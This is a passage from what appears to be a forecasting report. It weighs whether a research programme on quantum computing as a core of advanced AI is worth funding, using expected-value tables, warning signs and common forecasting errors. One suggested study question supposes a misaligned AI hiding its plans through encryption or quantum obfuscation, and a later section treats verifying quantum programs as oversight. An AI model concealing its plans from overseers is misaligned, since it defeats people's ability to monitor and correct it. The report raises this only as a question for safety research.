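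- A small study takes 500 hours, or 0.25 researcher-years. By working out what to watch for, it raises the chance of a timely warning to 85% and cuts the chance of a false alarm to 2%.

At a combined probability of 0.5%, starting the programme now is worth 0.5% × 2,000 − 50 = −40 researcher-years. Watching keeps 80% × 75% = 60% of the programme's expected benefit of 10 researcher-years, which is 6. Subtracting 1.7 for programmes that start after a true or false alarm and 0.2 for the watching itself leaves 4.1 researcher-years.

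| Plan | Net value at 0.1% | Net value at 0.5% | Net value at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | −48 | −40 | −20 |
| Watching only | −0.5 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Small study, then watching | −0.2 | 4.7 | 17.0 |

Watching is better than a full programme at every probability in the table, and the small study is worth slightly more than the effort it takes. At 0.1%, even watching is slightly worse than doing nothing, mostly because of false alarms. With these inputs, starting the programme immediately becomes the best plan only when the combined probability exceeds about 6%.

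The figure of 2,000 researcher-years is the easiest to dispute. If the programme were worth 10,000 researcher-years, it would break even at a probability of 0.5%, but watching would still be better because it keeps 60% of the value and rarely requires running the programme. Starting now therefore makes sense only if waiting would lose a large benefit. That might be true of a slow mathematical problem such as verification, which a funder could support without the rest of the programme.

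A 500-hour study could draw on the questions Sevilla and Moreno left open. Which AI designs would benefit more from quantum computers than from the same money spent on ordinary chips? Which known algorithms are too slow today but would become practical? Could a misaligned AI hide its plans more easily with ordinary encryption than in a quantum state? If it could, quantum obfuscation would add less to the danger, and a quantum core would be less likely to change research priorities. The study should also cover regulation, since Sevilla's request on that subject remains largely unanswered.

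### Signs that should raise the estimate

A sign is useful only if people agree on it beforehand, because excited observers can interpret almost any announcement as a breakthrough. The thresholds proposed below are high enough that ordinary progress wouldn't meet them.

| Sign | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end advantage on a mainstream machine learning task | A tenth of the best classical cost on a task AI companies already pay for, counting loading, every run and readout, with the lead lasting a year | None |
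| Practical quantum memory | A million addresses, under one failed lookup in a million, and less classical support hardware than would solve the problem directly | Nobody has built one of useful size |
| Thousands of fast logical qubits | At least 2,000, running a billion hard operations in 28 hours without a logical error | Fewer than 100 logical qubits, mostly in short demonstrations |
| AI laboratories buying quantum capacity | A leading laboratory spends 1% of its computing budget on quantum hardware to train or run a main model | No reported case |
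| A long delay in AI progress | METR's doubling time stays above 18 months for two years, or a binding international pause is likely to last at least three years | Doubling about every 3.6 months, and no such pause |

The one-year wait in the first row gives classical-computing researchers time to respond. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* notes that simulations on ordinary computers have since matched several experiments that at first seemed beyond them.

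Spending is a good sign because it is hard to fake, and at present it goes overwhelmingly to classical chips. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports contracts worth $800 billion for conventional AI chips and a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, one percent of the bill would be about $180 million a year. OpenAI has contracted for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum, which is developing a quantum computer that uses light (Popa, 2026, *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*). That investment doesn't meet the threshold, because a chipmaker can profit from quantum computers that do only chemistry.

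Suppose an end-to-end advantage is ten times as likely to appear in futures where quantum computing becomes core as in futures where it doesn't. Seeing this sign would then multiply the odds of a quantum core by ten. On the long timeline, the odds would rise from 1 to 9 (10%) to 10 to 9 (53%), and the combined probability would rise from 1.5% to about 8%. On the short timeline, the chance of a core would rise from 3% to 24%, but the combined probability would reach only 0.9%. With the 70–30 weighting, the total would be about 3%.

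Under these assumptions, therefore, even one striking sign wouldn't justify the full programme. An end-to-end advantage together with a long delay in AI progress would justify it, because the delay makes the long timeline much more likely. Either one alone should prompt a new 500-hour study.

### Signs that should lower it

Fast AI progress would lower the estimate most. If AI systems match top human experts at nearly every cognitive task before anyone has hundreds of logical qubits under continuous error correction, there is almost no chance that useful quantum hardware came first. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply that AI could reach that level before 2028.

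Hardware delays would lower it more gradually. One threshold is the end of 2032, three years after IBM's target date, if Starling still hasn't run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. Another is DARPA's 2033 deadline, if no company has shown by then that its quantum computer produces more value than it costs.

Better classical algorithms could remove the reason to use a quantum computer. Omanakuttan and colleagues' comparison for 8-SAT puzzles with n variables shows a fourth-power quantum speedup. If the classical solver's time grew as 2^(0.088n) instead of 2^(0.176n), the speedup would be only quadratic, and the overhead of error correction would cancel it out. Similar classical improvements for other optimisation and sampling problems would leave few uses that could make quantum computing a core part of advanced AI.

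Progress in oversight would make a quantum core less likely to change research priorities. A reasonable threshold for that progress is a demonstration that a classical computer can verify a million-operation quantum program using at most ten times the resources the program itself uses.

### Common errors

Two measures matter more than a quantum computer's qubit count: how many operations it can perform before an error ruins the answer, and how many it performs each second. The most common mistake is to count qubits instead. Helios has slightly fewer qubits than Willow but scored seven times as high on Proctor and colleagues' benchmark.

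Company roadmaps, which people also treat as forecasts, usually give the date when a machine will be ready if every step goes to plan. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that they all do is about 35%. In 2022 Schiffer noted that Google and IonQ were both aiming for 1,000 logical qubits around 2030, and advised caution. IBM currently plans to have about 200 in 2029. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* reports that public roadmaps target 100 to 200 logical qubits within three to five years, but it sets scalable fault tolerance as a goal for five to ten years.

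Multiplying unconditional probabilities can count doubt about the hardware twice, and splitting a condition into many steps can have a similar effect. If "core" is split into six steps and each gets a cautious-sounding 50%, the product is 1.6%. But if the first five steps have succeeded, quantum computing is working unusually well for AI, so the sixth is probably much more likely than 50%. It is better to estimate each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then check whether the product looks reasonable as a direct estimate.
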